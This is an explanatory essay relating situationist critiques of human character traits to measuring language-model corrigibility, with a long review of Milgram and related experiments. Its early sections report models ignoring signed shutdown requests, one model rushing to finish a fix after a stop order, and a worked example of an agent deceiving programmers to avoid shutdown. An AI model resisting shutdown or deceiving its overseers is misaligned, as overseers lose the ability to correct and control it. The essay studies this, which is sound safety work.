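# Situationism about human character and the corrigibility of language models

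## What corrigibility is and what a character trait is

Corrigibility is the disposition of an AI system to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people authorised to order them, and not to undermine their ability to do so. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and many now also run as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Developers want to know whether their models are corrigible, but a model may stop when told to in one task and ignore the instruction in another.

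*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran 63,000 tests of whether seven models stop when asked. Each test took a recorded session of software work, cut it off partway, inserted a request to stop, and noted what the model did next. The model could check a signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model whose parameters anyone can download, failed to stop in 0.9% of the tests built on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues to fix. It failed to stop in 11.7% of those built on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands. The two sets of tests also deliver the request differently and have different scoring rules, so the tasks alone may not explain the gap. Averaging the two figures to measure how corrigible Qwen is would give about 6%, which is far from its failure rate on either set.

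Philosophers have had a similar argument about people for decades. Situationism is the thesis that differences in situation explain behaviour better than broad traits such as honesty do, and that most people lack such traits. Its defenders cite experiments like Stanley Milgram's, in which most participants obeyed orders to give a stranger electric shocks they believed were dangerous. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) links the two debates by noting that many moral tests for language models assume that a model has stable values or character traits, while situationists reject the corresponding assumption about people.

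### The four conditions of corrigibility

The standard definition comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. An agent is corrigible, on their account, if it meets at least four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least to report the damage.
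4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and shut it down, even while it modifies itself or builds new systems.

They describe shutdown as only "a brute form of correction". They study it because it is simple enough to model, and because an agent with almost any goal will achieve more by staying switched on and so has a reason to resist.

An agent can satisfy the first condition and still break the second. Soares and colleagues prove this for an agent that acts to maximise a score. If nobody presses its shutdown button, the score depends on how well its work goes. If somebody does, the agent gets a fixed score for shutting down and a lower one for refusing, so it always shuts down when the button is pressed. For example, suppose its work is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 2, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. If the agent leaves them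 alone, it scores 6 points on average. If deceiving them lowers the value of its work to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, it averages 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3 points, so it deceives them. Making shutdown worth much more than the work creates the opposite problem, because the agent then has a reason to get its own button pressed. Testing only whether the agent shuts down when the button is pressed would reveal neither problem.

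Shutdown experiments mostly test only the first condition. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a model that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant in their tests. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) use a benchmark of 904 scenarios whose corrigibility category covers accepting valid corrections as well as responding to shutdown, and they note that the two "need not correlate". But they score manipulation and deception separately from corrigibility. Mistral Large 3 averaged 3.84 out of 5 on corrigibility and 2.39 on avoiding manipulation. The manipulation scenarios mostly concern users, not programmers, so the low score does not by itself show that the model breached the second condition. It does show that a good corrigibility score may be weak evidence that a model meets that condition.

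Some researchers measure less than this, and others ask for more. *OPIUM* (2026), a paper on steering models by intervening on their internal layers, calls corrigibility a "trait" and scores it with 80 multiple-choice questions. These record which answer a model favours, not what it does when somebody interrupts its work. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, want a model whose single overriding aim is to empower the person in charge to guide and correct it. In one example, that person tells an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank instead. They count this as a failure of corrigibility, even though the act is kind. They also list "shutdown compliance across varying contexts" among the tests such a model should pass, so consistency across situations is part of what they are looking for.

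### What a context is

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines context as the set of tokens a model works from when it generates a response. The context includes the developer's instructions, tool descriptions, the messages so far, and any data the tools have returned. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a model takes a context $c$ and generates a probability distribution $p(r \mid c)$ over possible responses $r$.

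A trained model's behaviour depends on context because little else varies. Its parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next, so if it stops when told to on Monday but continues on Tuesday, either the context was different or the random draw from the distribution was. (Developers can also change settings, such as how much the draw favours the most likely tokens.) Experimenters can therefore give a model exactly the same situation a thousand times. Psychologists cannot do this with a person, whose behaviour may also depend on a bad night's sleep or an old grudge.

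*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one explanation of why a small change in the text can make a large difference to conduct. A model first learns to predict text of all kinds, and so learns to simulate the many characters who appear in it. Later training refines one of these, the helpful Assistant, and the response to a user is roughly what the model predicts this character would write next. On this account, the context is evidence about who is speaking and what is going on. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is, but it fits cases such as one that Biyani and colleagues report. The model Kimi K3 received a warning that its token budget was nearly used up, with an order to stop at once. It treated the order as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

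### Dispositions and traits

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way when certain conditions arise. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (2024) explains that philosophers identify a disposition by a stimulus condition and a manifestation, joined by a conditional of the form "if x were S, x would M". Fragile glass would break if somebody struck it. An honest witness would tell the truth if a lawyer asked for it, and a model disposed to stop would stop if its operator told it to. For a model, and probably for the witness too, the conditional needs to include the probability of the manifestation.

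A character trait is a lasting disposition that people use to explain and predict how someone acts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* adds that philosophers usually take virtues and vices to be robust as well as long-lasting. Situationists dispute the robustness. The philosopher John Doris did much to start the debate with his book *Lack of Character* (2002). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), he defines a global trait as one that appears reliably both when the same kind of situation recurs and across widely different situations that call for it, including ones that make it hard. A globally honest woman hands back excess change week after week and is also truthful on her tax return, in examinations and with her husband. A globally corrigible model stops whenever an authorised person tells it to,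 whether it is fixing a bug or working on a long research project, and whether it is at the first step or the last.

A local trait is tied to one narrow kind of situation. According to Metapsychology's review of *Lack of Character*, Doris would replace plain honesty with traits such as "honest about returning excess change" and "honest on tax returns". Somebody might have one and lack the other. "Stops on request while fixing software issues" would also be a local trait.

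Psychologists distinguish two kinds of steadiness. Temporal stability is the degree to which behaviour repeats when the same kind of situation recurs. For example, the woman returns the change this week as she did last week, and the model stops as often in a second batch of bug-fixing tests as in the first. Cross-situational consistency is the degree to which those who show a trait more than others in one situation also do so in different ones. Because this measure is comparative, it can be high even when behaviour changes greatly between situations. If the people who are most scrupulous about returning change are also the most scrupulous about tax, consistency is high, even if everyone cheats far more on tax. The results from Biyani and colleagues show a similar pattern. Qwen and DeepSeek V4 Pro were the two models most likely to carry on in both the bug-fixing and the command-line tests,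 so the ranking held up fairly well, even though Qwen's own rate of carrying on rose thirteenfold. The ranking is useful for choosing a model, but an operator can't use it to predict how often Qwen will stop.

Ward and colleagues define a model's traits relative to particular situations. They choose a set of inputs, collect the model's responses, and apply a function that turns all the responses into a score, such as the percentage of truthful answers. The model exhibits a trait consistently to the extent that repeated samples from the same set of inputs give similar scores. For shutdown, the score might be the non-compliance rate, the share of shutdown requests after which a model does not stop. A model that failed to stop after very close to 12% of requests in every batch would then count as consistent. Consistency in this sense is therefore closer to temporal stability, and it doesn't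 support conclusions about other kinds of input.

All of this depends on being able to say when two situations are of the same kind, which is not easy. According to the review of *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Doris leaves it unclear what a "situation" is. If honesty varies between friends and strangers, honesty among friends might also vary with mood or hurry. The same problem of ever narrower kinds of situation can arise with models. On SWE-chat, a third set of tests made from recorded conversations between developers and coding agents, Qwen failed to stop 6.1% of the time overall, but 18.2% of the time when the request was a plain instruction to stop now. Some psychologists use such variation to describe a person. Their description, called an if-then profile, is a stable pattern in which each kind of situation has its own typical behaviour, so someone may be reliably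 frank with colleagues and reliably evasive with officials.

### Praise, prediction and assurance

People use a word like "honest" for several purposes, and evidence that is good enough for one purpose can be too weak for another.

One purpose of attributing a character trait to someone is to praise them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal that defines a character trait as a personality trait that makes it appropriate to assess its owner by the relevant norms. For this purpose, the reasons behind an act matter. A clerk who leaves the till alone because of the camera gets no credit for honesty. In Aristotle's ethics, as *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes, a virtuous person may do the same thing as a merely continent one, who does right against the pull of desire. Soares and colleagues draw a related distinction, but out of concern for safety rather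 than merit. They think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", and would prefer one in which the incentive to resist never arises.

A trait word can also be used to predict behavior. An employer who hears that an applicant is honest learns how the applicant will probably behave, which is useful even if the prediction is right only more often than not. Motives matter here only if they affect future behavior. One lapse doesn't refute the prediction, because the employer wants to know how the applicant will generally behave. Calling Qwen "less corrigible" than GPT-5.6-Sol, which stayed at or below 0.3% on all three sets of tests, is a prediction of this kind, and it is reasonable for work that resembles the tests.

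Assurance is much more demanding. A bank that gives one person sole access to its vault wants to be able to rule out theft, and an excellent average is not enough for that. Soares and colleagues are asking for assurance when they write that incorrigible behaviour "must be systematically averted" in any agent meant to have significant autonomy. Testing alone is a slow way to get it. On SWE-chat, four of the seven models never failed to stop in 3,000 tests each. If the tests were independent, the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) would give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below one in a thousand. A model that received a million stop requests could still ignore several hundred of them. But the tests were not independent, since all 3,000 came from the same 50 sessions. If failure depends on the session, 50 sessions without one are still consistent with failures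 in up to about 6% of sessions. Even that figure covers only sessions like the recorded ones, and the failure an operator most fears may come in a situation nobody thought to record.

### Three views

Few authors have argued directly from situationism to corrigibility, so the views that follow are partly reconstructions from neighbouring work.

The first argument is that human inconsistency justifies a lower standard for models. We call people honest and trust them with money even though their honesty varies with the situation, so we should also call a model corrigible if it nearly always stops when told to.

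A second view is that describing models by their traits is misleading, as situationists say it is for people. Calling a model corrigible invites people to assume that it will behave on untested tasks as it did on tested ones, and the experiments on humans cast doubt on that kind of inference.

The third view holds that the word "corrigible" is worth keeping, but only for stated kinds of situation. A model might be corrigible for signed stop requests during software work but not, or not yet, for anything else. Thorstad (2026) comes close to this view in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, where he ties the demand for shutdown to specified circumstances.

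## The situationist case against character traits in people

All three views depend on the claim that people behave inconsistently, which comes from a handful of psychology studies done between the 1920s and the 1970s. Doris and another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, later based an argument about ethics on these studies. Some of the studies have held up much better than others.

### Honesty in schoolchildren

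In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave American schoolchildren chances to cheat and recorded who took them. One method was to copy the pupils' test papers secretly and then let the pupils mark the originals themselves. According to *Vindicating virtue* (Croom, 2014), a critique of situationism, the project covered 10,865 children aged 8 to 16 in 23 communities and used 33 tests of honesty, altruism and self-control in classrooms, at home, at play and in athletics.

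Hartshorne and May then worked out whether the children who did well on one test also did well on the others. The correlation between any two tests averaged about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. (Many accounts give 0.23 for honesty, though Croom gives that figure for altruism.) To see how weak this is, pick two children at random and suppose that the first is the more honest on one test. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that she is also the more honest on another test is

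$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.2)}{\pi} \approx 0.56,$$

which is slightly better than tossing a coin. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation". Of all the classic studies, theirs bears most directly on cross-situational consistency, because they tested the same children in several situations.

Walter Mischel generalised the point in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He reviewed decades of personality research and found that the correlation between people's trait scores on questionnaires and their behaviour rarely rose above about 0.30. Correlations between behaviour in different situations were usually no higher. Psychologists came to treat 0.30 as a ceiling. At that correlation, if an employer picks the higher scorer of two applicants on an honesty questionnaire, there is about a 60% chance that this applicant will behave more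 honestly than the other.

A correlation of 0.30 means that the trait score accounts for 9% of the variation in behaviour, since that share is the square of the correlation. The other 91% includes chance and measurement error as well as any effect of the situation. The ceiling applies to behaviour on single occasions, and defenders of traits soon pointed out that averaging over many occasions raises it. Mischel's own argument was simpler. According to *Character and Consistency*, the second chapter of Doris's *Lack of Character*, he held that the usual idea of a trait assumes very consistent behaviour and that nobody had demonstrated such consistency.

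### A late appointment, a found coin and a silent companion

Other psychologists changed one feature of a situation and observed how people behaved. John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) recruited 47 students at Princeton Theological Seminary and sent each to another building to give a talk. The experimenters told some students that they had a few minutes to spare, some that the assistant was ready for them, and some that they were already late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in an alley, coughing and groaning.

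Darley and Batson kept the data from 40 students. Of these, 5 of the 8 with time to spare (63%) offered some kind of help, as did 10 of the 22 in the middle group (45%) and 1 of the 10 who were late (10%). The groups were small, so a couple of students acting differently would have changed the percentages substantially. The experiment also tested whether the topic of the students' talk affected helping. Some were about to speak on careers and others on the parable of the Good Samaritan, but the topic made no statistically significant difference.

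Alice Isen and Paula Levin (1972) left a dime in the coin return of some pay phones in shopping malls in San Francisco and Philadelphia. When a caller walked away, a woman working with the experimenters dropped a folder of papers in the caller's path. Of the 16 callers who had found a dime, 14 helped her pick up the papers, compared with 1 of the 25 who had not found one.

In a third experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among those central to the debate, participants heard a crash in the next room and a woman screaming in pain. Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin (1969) found that 70% of those who were alone tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise.

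Each person in these experiments faced only one version of the situation, so the experiments don't measure how consistent any one person was. But if the groups were alike to begin with, the gap between them is the minimum share of people who would have acted differently in the other version. If 88% of people help after finding a dime and 4% help otherwise, then at least 84% would help in the first case but not in the second. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, illustrates this with two imaginary callers. Jeff is always scheming to enlarge his property holdings, and Nina takes in stray cats. Most people would expect Nina to help and Jeff to walk on. But if the experiment is right, Jeff will probably help after finding a dime, and Nina probably won't help if she finds nothing.

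### Milgram's obedience experiments

Stanley Milgram ran his first published experiment (1963) in a laboratory at Yale University with 40 men aged 20 to 50. Each man believed he was helping to study how punishment affects learning. He read out a memory test to a "learner" in another room and gave him an electric shock for every wrong answer. The shocks were fake, and the learner was working with Milgram. The switches rose in steps of 15 volts from 15 to 450, with labels running from "Slight Shock" through "Danger: Severe Shock" to "XXX". If the man hesitated, the experimenter had four increasingly firm replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

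The learner did not protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. After 315 volts he fell silent. All 40 men went as far as 300 volts, and 26 (65%) went to 450. Of the 14 who refused to continue, nine stopped at one of the first two opportunities after the pounding began.

In a later version, Experiment 5, participants could hear the learner throughout. By 270 volts he was screaming and demanding to be released. Again 65% of participants continued to 450 volts, and the average highest shock was 360 volts. Milgram also described the set-up to other people and asked what they would do. On average they expected to stop at around 150 volts, and none expected to go past 300. They thought that at most 1 or 2% of other people would reach 450 volts, which was too low by a factor of at least thirty. They had expected ordinary decency to protect the learner, and for Doris this mistake matters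 as much as the obedience does.

The experiment by itself shows that most people will do a terrible thing in one situation. To show that the situation made the difference, Milgram had to change it, and he ran many variations:

- When he moved the experiment from Yale to an office building in Bridgeport, Connecticut, 19 of 40 participants went to 450 volts. That is 47.5% instead of 65%, but with groups of this size the difference could be chance.
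- When an ordinary man gave the orders instead of the experimenter, only 4 of 20 participants obeyed to the end. Chance is a poor explanation of this drop.
- When two authorities gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, participants stopped there or one step later.
- When participants chose the voltage themselves, very few gave the maximum.
- When two other "teachers" refused to go on, most participants refused as well.

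The last two results come from *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* (2024), a Scientific American article by Doris, the psychologist Laura Niemi and the philosopher Edouard Machery. The variations show that few participants wanted to hurt the learner, and that most people of the sort who obeyed in one version would have stopped in another.

### The argument

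Harman's *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999) and Doris's work of 1998 and 2002 used these findings against the idea that people have global traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a reconstruction of their shared reasoning by the philosopher Christian Miller. It starts from Doris's definition of a global trait and runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone with a global trait acts in line with it reliably across widely different situations, even hard ones.
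2. So if most people had global traits such as honesty or compassion, careful observation would find most people acting in line with them across such situations.
3. Careful observation finds that they don't. Their behaviour changes greatly with the situation, often because of something trivial.
4. Therefore, there is good reason to believe that most people do not have global traits.

In *Character and Consistency*, Doris takes "reliably" in the first premise to mean with a "markedly above chance probability", a phrase he admits is imprecise. He doesn't require more because an honest person may lie once. He also argues that only some situations are good tests of a trait. If everyone at a party is chatting happily, a guest who chats gives little evidence of being an extrovert. Doris calls a situation diagnostic if it makes the behaviour hard enough that some people fail to do it.

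One could object that a trait may exist without ever showing, as when a man is friendly but too shy to act on it. Doris replies that this is a puzzle about how to define dispositions, while he is concerned with the evidence for ascribing them. If somebody repeatedly fails to act in a friendly way, those who call him friendly have to explain why.

Harman and Doris think the experiments give positive reason to believe that most people lack character traits, which is a stronger claim than that the evidence for traits is missing. Doris accepts that a few people may be truly virtuous or truly vicious. Their main target was the tradition in ethics that goes back to Aristotle, who described good character as "firm and unchangeable" and thought that a virtuous person would never do hateful things. In that tradition, a virtuous person is supposed to act well even in the kind of situation that Milgram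 created.

### Where Harman and Doris part

Harman's early position was more sweeping. According to the PhilArchive abstract of his 1999 paper, there is no evidence that people have character traits in the relevant sense, and we should learn to stop attributing such traits because doing so "leads to much evil". A year later he wrote that "we need to abandon all talk of virtue and character".

Harman supports his case against character traits by explaining why nearly everyone believes in them. Social psychologists use the term "fundamental attribution error" for the habit of explaining what people do by their character while overlooking their circumstances. For example, a passer-by who sees a seminarian hurry past a groaning man might think the seminarian callous, without knowing that somebody has just told him he is late. If people make this mistake all the time, their confidence that traits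 exist is poor evidence that they do. *Skepticism about Character Traits* (Harman 2009) compares them to psychotherapists who are sure from personal experience that their own kind of therapy works.

By then Harman had become more cautious. He writes that social psychology undermines the confidence that character traits obviously exist, but he does not think it demonstrates that there are none. He would still prefer to speak only of virtuous acts, not virtuous people. On that approach, we can say that the men who went to 450 volts acted badly without deciding what sort of men they were.

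Doris accepts that people have local traits, which are dispositions to behave a certain way in a particular kind of situation, and he thinks they can be very narrow. Someone might reliably help a stranger pick up dropped papers after finding a coin in a payphone's coin return, and reliably fail to help when the coin return is empty. Doris jokingly calls the first of these traits "dime-finding, dropped-paper compassion". He accepts that behaviour is often stable when the same kind of situation recurs, and that people differ in their local traits. He thinks one could predict a good deal of what someone would do from a fairly complete list of their local traits, but that those traits would not amount to a broad trait like honesty or compassion.

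He also thinks that good and bad local traits coexist in the same person. One of his examples is Eduard Wirths, a doctor who secretly treated Jewish patients after the Nazis made it illegal and then became a war criminal at Auschwitz.

Friends and colleagues seem fairly consistent, which is an obvious difficulty for Doris. Local traits help him answer it, because people mostly see each other in a narrow range of situations. A woman who is scrupulous at the office every day may be showing one local trait repeatedly, and her colleagues don't know how she behaves elsewhere. This also makes his view hard to refute from everyday experience, since any regularity people notice could come from either the person or the sameness of her circumstances. Only observation across different situations can separate the two, so the debate depends heavily on a small number of experiments.

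### Choosing one's situations

If character is unreliable, Doris argues, people should put less effort into strengthening it and more into noticing and choosing their situations. He imagines someone whose spouse is away when a colleague she has long flirted with invites her to dinner, with fine wine. If she trusts in her own good character, she will see no harm in going. If she takes Milgram's results seriously, she will stay at home, because although she is sure that she values fidelity, she doubts that she will act on that value "once the candles are lit and the wine begins to flow".

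The advice works by moving the decision to an earlier and easier moment. Declining an invitation over the telephone is easier than leaving after dinner, so good intentions are most effective during the call. Doris thinks we should also often blame people for carelessly accepting the invitation rather than for weakness of will at the end of the evening.

So imitating a better person can be dangerous. Doris borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Smith, in which a man has just lost a hard game of squash. A perfectly rational person would shake his opponent's hand, but this man is so angry that if he tries, he will probably hit his opponent. He should force a smile and leave. Similarly, a perfectly virtuous person could go to the dinner without risk, but would advise most people not to.

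Harman reaches a similar conclusion about societies. He would put less emphasis on building character and more on arranging institutions to keep people out of situations where they will act badly.

Doris acknowledges that his advice has limits. People who have read about Milgram's experiment would probably recognise it if they walked into it, but they may not recognise the same thing happening in a meeting at work. If something as small as an empty coin return can change what people do, they cannot spot every danger in advance. Doris supports the advice with the dinner example and Milgram's survey of predictions, but cites no test of whether people who follow it behave better. The advice also relies on people being steadier when they are calm, which is plausible but is itself a claim about how behaviour depends on the situation.

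### How the experiments have held up

Croom describes two failed attempts to repeat the coin study. In the first, by Blevins and Murphy (1974), 6 of the 15 people who found a dime helped (40%), as did 15 of the 35 who did not find one (43%). In the second, Weyant and Clark (1976) left what looked like a lost letter for callers to post, a test taken from *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, a 1975 follow-up to the original study. The letter was posted by 12 of the 54 people who found a dime (22%) and 15 of the 52 who did not (29%). In both attempts, people who found a dime helped slightly less often. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that other studies suggest people in a good mood are more helpful, so a smaller effect may be real. But nothing since has supported the original gap of 84 percentage points, which Doris used to open his 1998 paper.

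Doris also cited the Stanford prison experiment, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. Critics have since called for the experiment's removal from psychology textbooks.

Evidence about bystanders is mixed. Philpot and colleagues (2019) watched 219 security camera recordings of public aggression in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander stepped in during 91% of the incidents. That seems far from the 7% in the experiment with the screaming woman, but each incident had about 16 bystanders on average, and fewer than 4 of them intervened.

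Milgram's baseline experiment has the best replication record. Niemi, Machery and Doris count at least three close repetitions by Milgram himself and 20 later replications around the world, some much less faithful to the original. Doris is not a neutral judge, but the later results support him. The three also reexamined Milgram's data on whether participants believed the shocks were real. Most participants said they had, and those who obeyed believed it about as much as those who refused.

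Ethical rules no longer allow researchers to repeat the full experiment, so recent studies use a shorter version from *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009). Burger stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out, because about four-fifths of those who passed this point in Milgram's Experiment 5 had gone on to 450 volts. In Burger's study, 70% were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's participants.

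Polish psychologists have since found even higher rates of obedience. One of them, Tomasz Grzyb, says in Medical Xpress' *Conducting the milgram experiment in Poland, psychologists show people still obey* (2017) that a "striking majority" were still willing to give the shocks. In *Authority Knows No Gender* (2025), Grzyb, Doliński and Cantarero tested 80 volunteers with either a man or a woman in charge. According to Karina Petrova's report for PsyPost, *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (2026), 90% obeyed the man and 88% the woman until the experiment ended at the tenth switch.

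The evidence is weaker on what makes obedience rise or fall. In *Doubting the power of prestige* (2025), Grzyb and colleagues varied the location of the experiment and the reason they gave for it. Neither made a significant difference to obedience, which adds to doubts about the drop Milgram saw in Bridgeport. But *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that participants may obey less when their role includes teaching the learner. Researchers also dispute what the original participants were doing, since audio recordings suggest that even the obedient ones often broke the rules of the memory test.

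### What the evidence still supports

Without the coin study, the third premise needs rewording, because there is no longer good reason to think that trivial details regularly decide whether people behave well. The remaining experiments involve things most people would recognise as pressures: an insistent scientist, an appointment, a companion who acts as if nothing is wrong. They show that these pressures can lead many people, and sometimes most, to act in ways they otherwise would not.

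How much the situationist argument damages belief in character traits depends on how reliably a person must behave to count as having one. If honesty or compassion must hold up even under severe pressure, as Aristotle thought, then Milgram's results are strong evidence that most people lack compassion. But an employer who calls a clerk honest usually means something weaker, such as that she won't steal in the ordinary course of her job, and Milgram's results provide little evidence against that.

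The low correlations are a problem for the weaker meaning as well. A teacher who sees a child refuse to cheat in one test learns very little about whether the child would cheat at sport. Still, a correlation of 0.2 across thousands of children is not due to chance, and 14 of the 40 men in Milgram's first experiment refused to go on while the other 26 obeyed the same orders. Both findings count against Harman's early claim that studies had failed to find relevant differences between people. They do not prove that the men who refused had a global trait, since a local one would explain their refusal equally well.

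The evidence is strongest on predicting behavior in new and difficult situations. None of Milgram's respondents expected to go past 300 volts, though they had known themselves all their lives. They would have predicted better by ignoring what they knew of their own characters and asking what other people had done in the same laboratory. Doris recommends this method in general, since the safest guess is that a person in a particular situation will do "pretty much as most others would". In Milgram's Experiment 5, that guess would have been right for about two in three people.

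## How defenders of character traits reply

Most philosophers who have written about Harman and Doris's argument reject it, but they disagree about where it goes wrong. Some say the experiments did not measure character, while others say nobody ever thought good character was common. Psychologists have mostly replied with statistics and new theories of what a trait is. Several of these replies defend the idea of virtue well, but fewer help an employer or a parent predict what a particular person will do.

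### How the person sees the situation

Hartshorne and May treated a child as inconsistent if he copied answers in one test but left the money alone in another. Sreenivasan (2002), in *Errors about errors*, accepts data like theirs for the sake of argument but disputes the interpretation. He thinks situationists ignore how the participants themselves understood the situation, count behaviour only marginally connected with the trait, and overlook that virtue is a matter of responding rightly, which a record of what people did may not capture.

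In *An Aristotelian Critique of Situationism*, Kristjánsson (2008) reports criticisms by William Damon, a child psychologist who studied Hartshorne and May's method in detail. Damon doubts that the children they tested saw lying, stealing and copying as instances of one thing called dishonesty. The children may not have thought that breaking a silly rule in a party game was cheating. If they realised they were being tested, they may have thought the test was about loyalty to friends, in which case a child who shared answers would have been doing well.

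The philosopher Rachana Kamtekar makes the point more generally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks a virtue is a disposition to respond appropriately to one's situation in judgement and feeling as well as in action. Consistency should therefore be judged by a person's own values, goals and plans. Suppose a woman reports her working hours truthfully and lies to a violent man about where her sister is staying. Her reasons for acting are consistent, even though someone who only counted true statements would call her inconsistent.

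People can also do the same thing for different reasons. Kristjánsson imagines ten people at a bus stop when a distressed girl asks for 80p to get home. Five give her money, and an experimenter would record all five as generous, but Kristjánsson thinks only two are. Of the other three, one gives so that people will see him do it, one hands her £50 though he can barely make a living, and one feels nothing for her but follows his principles.

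Some defenders apply the same thinking to Milgram's experiments. Cooperation and respect for legitimate authority are virtues up to a point, so the participants may have been torn between these virtues and compassion. Kristjánsson accepts that they took cooperation and respect for authority too far, but he thinks this is different from being cruel.

Doris answers that conduct matters as well as outlook. It would be a poor epitaph, he writes, to say of a man that "his ethical perceptions were unfailingly admirable, although he behaved only averagely". He adds that moral perception may depend on the situation too. Some of the hurried seminarians seem not to have registered that the man in the alley needed help, so haste affected what they noticed as well as what they did.

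Kristjánsson replies that feelings are steadier than actions. Many of Milgram's participants showed great strain as they obeyed. Those with more developed moral reasoning also reported a stronger wish to stop, but they were no more likely to stop. These feelings are some credit to the participants, but they would not have spared the learner if the shocks had been real.

Hartshorne and May had already conceded part of the point about interpretation. In a passage quoted in Alzola's *The Possibility of Virtue* (2012), they write that people behave similarly in different situations to the extent that the situations are alike and that people understand them as opportunities for honesty or deception. So both sides can agree that a person's understanding of the situation matters. But an outsider must then know how someone will see a situation before predicting what she will do in it. If defenders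 work out her view only afterwards, they can explain away any lapse. In *Character and Consistency*, Doris warns that a theory of personality this lenient about behaviour would be impossible to refute. Kamtekar's proposal that psychologists study what participants have in mind when they make moral decisions would help with this.

### Virtue as a rare achievement

Defenders of Aristotle most often reply that virtue is rare. Aristotle placed most adults somewhere between those who give in to temptation and those who resist it with effort, and thought few people become virtuous. If he was right, we should expect results like Milgram's, and they suggest that people need more moral education.

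Kristjánsson even finds the experiments encouraging, because he takes them to show that 20–30% of people have robustly virtuous traits. That is too quick. Acting well in one experiment is not the same as having a robust trait. Suppose 30% of people pass each of two hard tests, and that the results have the correlation of about 0.2 that Hartshorne and May found. The share who pass both is

$$0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \approx 0.13,$$

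or 13%, and each further test would reduce it.

Doris thinks the rarity reply takes away much of the appeal of Aristotle's ethics, which is that it seems to describe a condition ordinary people could reach, or at least approach, with the right upbringing. He also asks how much good it does to reflect on a handful of extraordinary people. Kristjánsson answers that Aristotle thought the young learn partly by emulation, which is the distress they feel at lacking something honourable that others have and that they could acquire.

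Some virtue theorists object to the ideal of perfect virtue for other reasons. Curzer (2023) argues that if virtuous people must think, feel and act perfectly on every occasion, virtue is no different from heroic virtue, and people who reliably do good but not great things would lack virtue. His view is closer to how most people use the word. But a lower standard also makes the theory easier to test. If ordinary decent people are virtuous, any large experiment should include many of them, so their behaviour counts as evidence again.

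The rarity reply answers only the weaker of two situationist claims that Paris (2017) separates in *Scepticism about Virtue and the Five-Factor Model of Personality*. The weaker claim is that few people are virtuous, which Aristotle already believed. The stronger is that most people lack the kind of dispositions that virtue is made from, which hold steady over time and across situations. Paris compares the distinction to the difference between saying that few people become scientists and saying that few people have the mental equipment to become one. To answer the stronger claim, defenders need evidence that ordinary people have broad traits of some sort.

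The reply also does little for anyone who uses character in practice. Spino (2020), in *Situationism and the Virtues of Business*, argues that the usual replies to situationism, whether or not they work for virtue theory in general, cannot save an approach to business ethics that aims to develop good character. An employer has a similar problem, because if honesty is rare, she has no reason to expect it of the next applicant.

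### Whether the tests were fair

Piovarchy (2022) argues in *Situationism and trait-eliciting situations* that a situation is usually a poor test of someone's character when it reduces their capacity to avoid doing wrong. Stress, ambiguity and unfamiliar surroundings make people worse at recognising and responding to many kinds of reasons. A fluent French speaker may stumble over a simple sentence if a fire alarm has just woken her, but she still knows French. Similarly, Milgram's participants may have had compassion that they were temporarily unable to act on.

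Defenders of character traits risk calling a test unfair whenever people fail it. Piovarchy's *Situationism, capacities and culpability* (2022) proposes that a factor impaired people's capacities if impairment best explains a change in their pattern of responses. Hurry would presumably count as such a factor if hurried people also overlooked things with no moral importance, such as a friend waving from across the street. Piovarchy concludes that participants in many situationist experiments are mostly excused for what they did.

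The philosopher Ernest Sosa draws a similar comparison with driving. Drink, tiredness and mobile phones make people drive worse, some perhaps by a surprising amount, but nobody concluded that there is no such thing as the ability to drive. Paris is not fully persuaded, because rules, surveillance and maintained roads keep driving conditions within narrow limits. If wheels only sometimes turned and brakes only sometimes worked, he writes, competent driving would be superhuman. He thinks we can assume that moral life is, or could be, as orderly as a road system only if we already assume that most people have broad traits.

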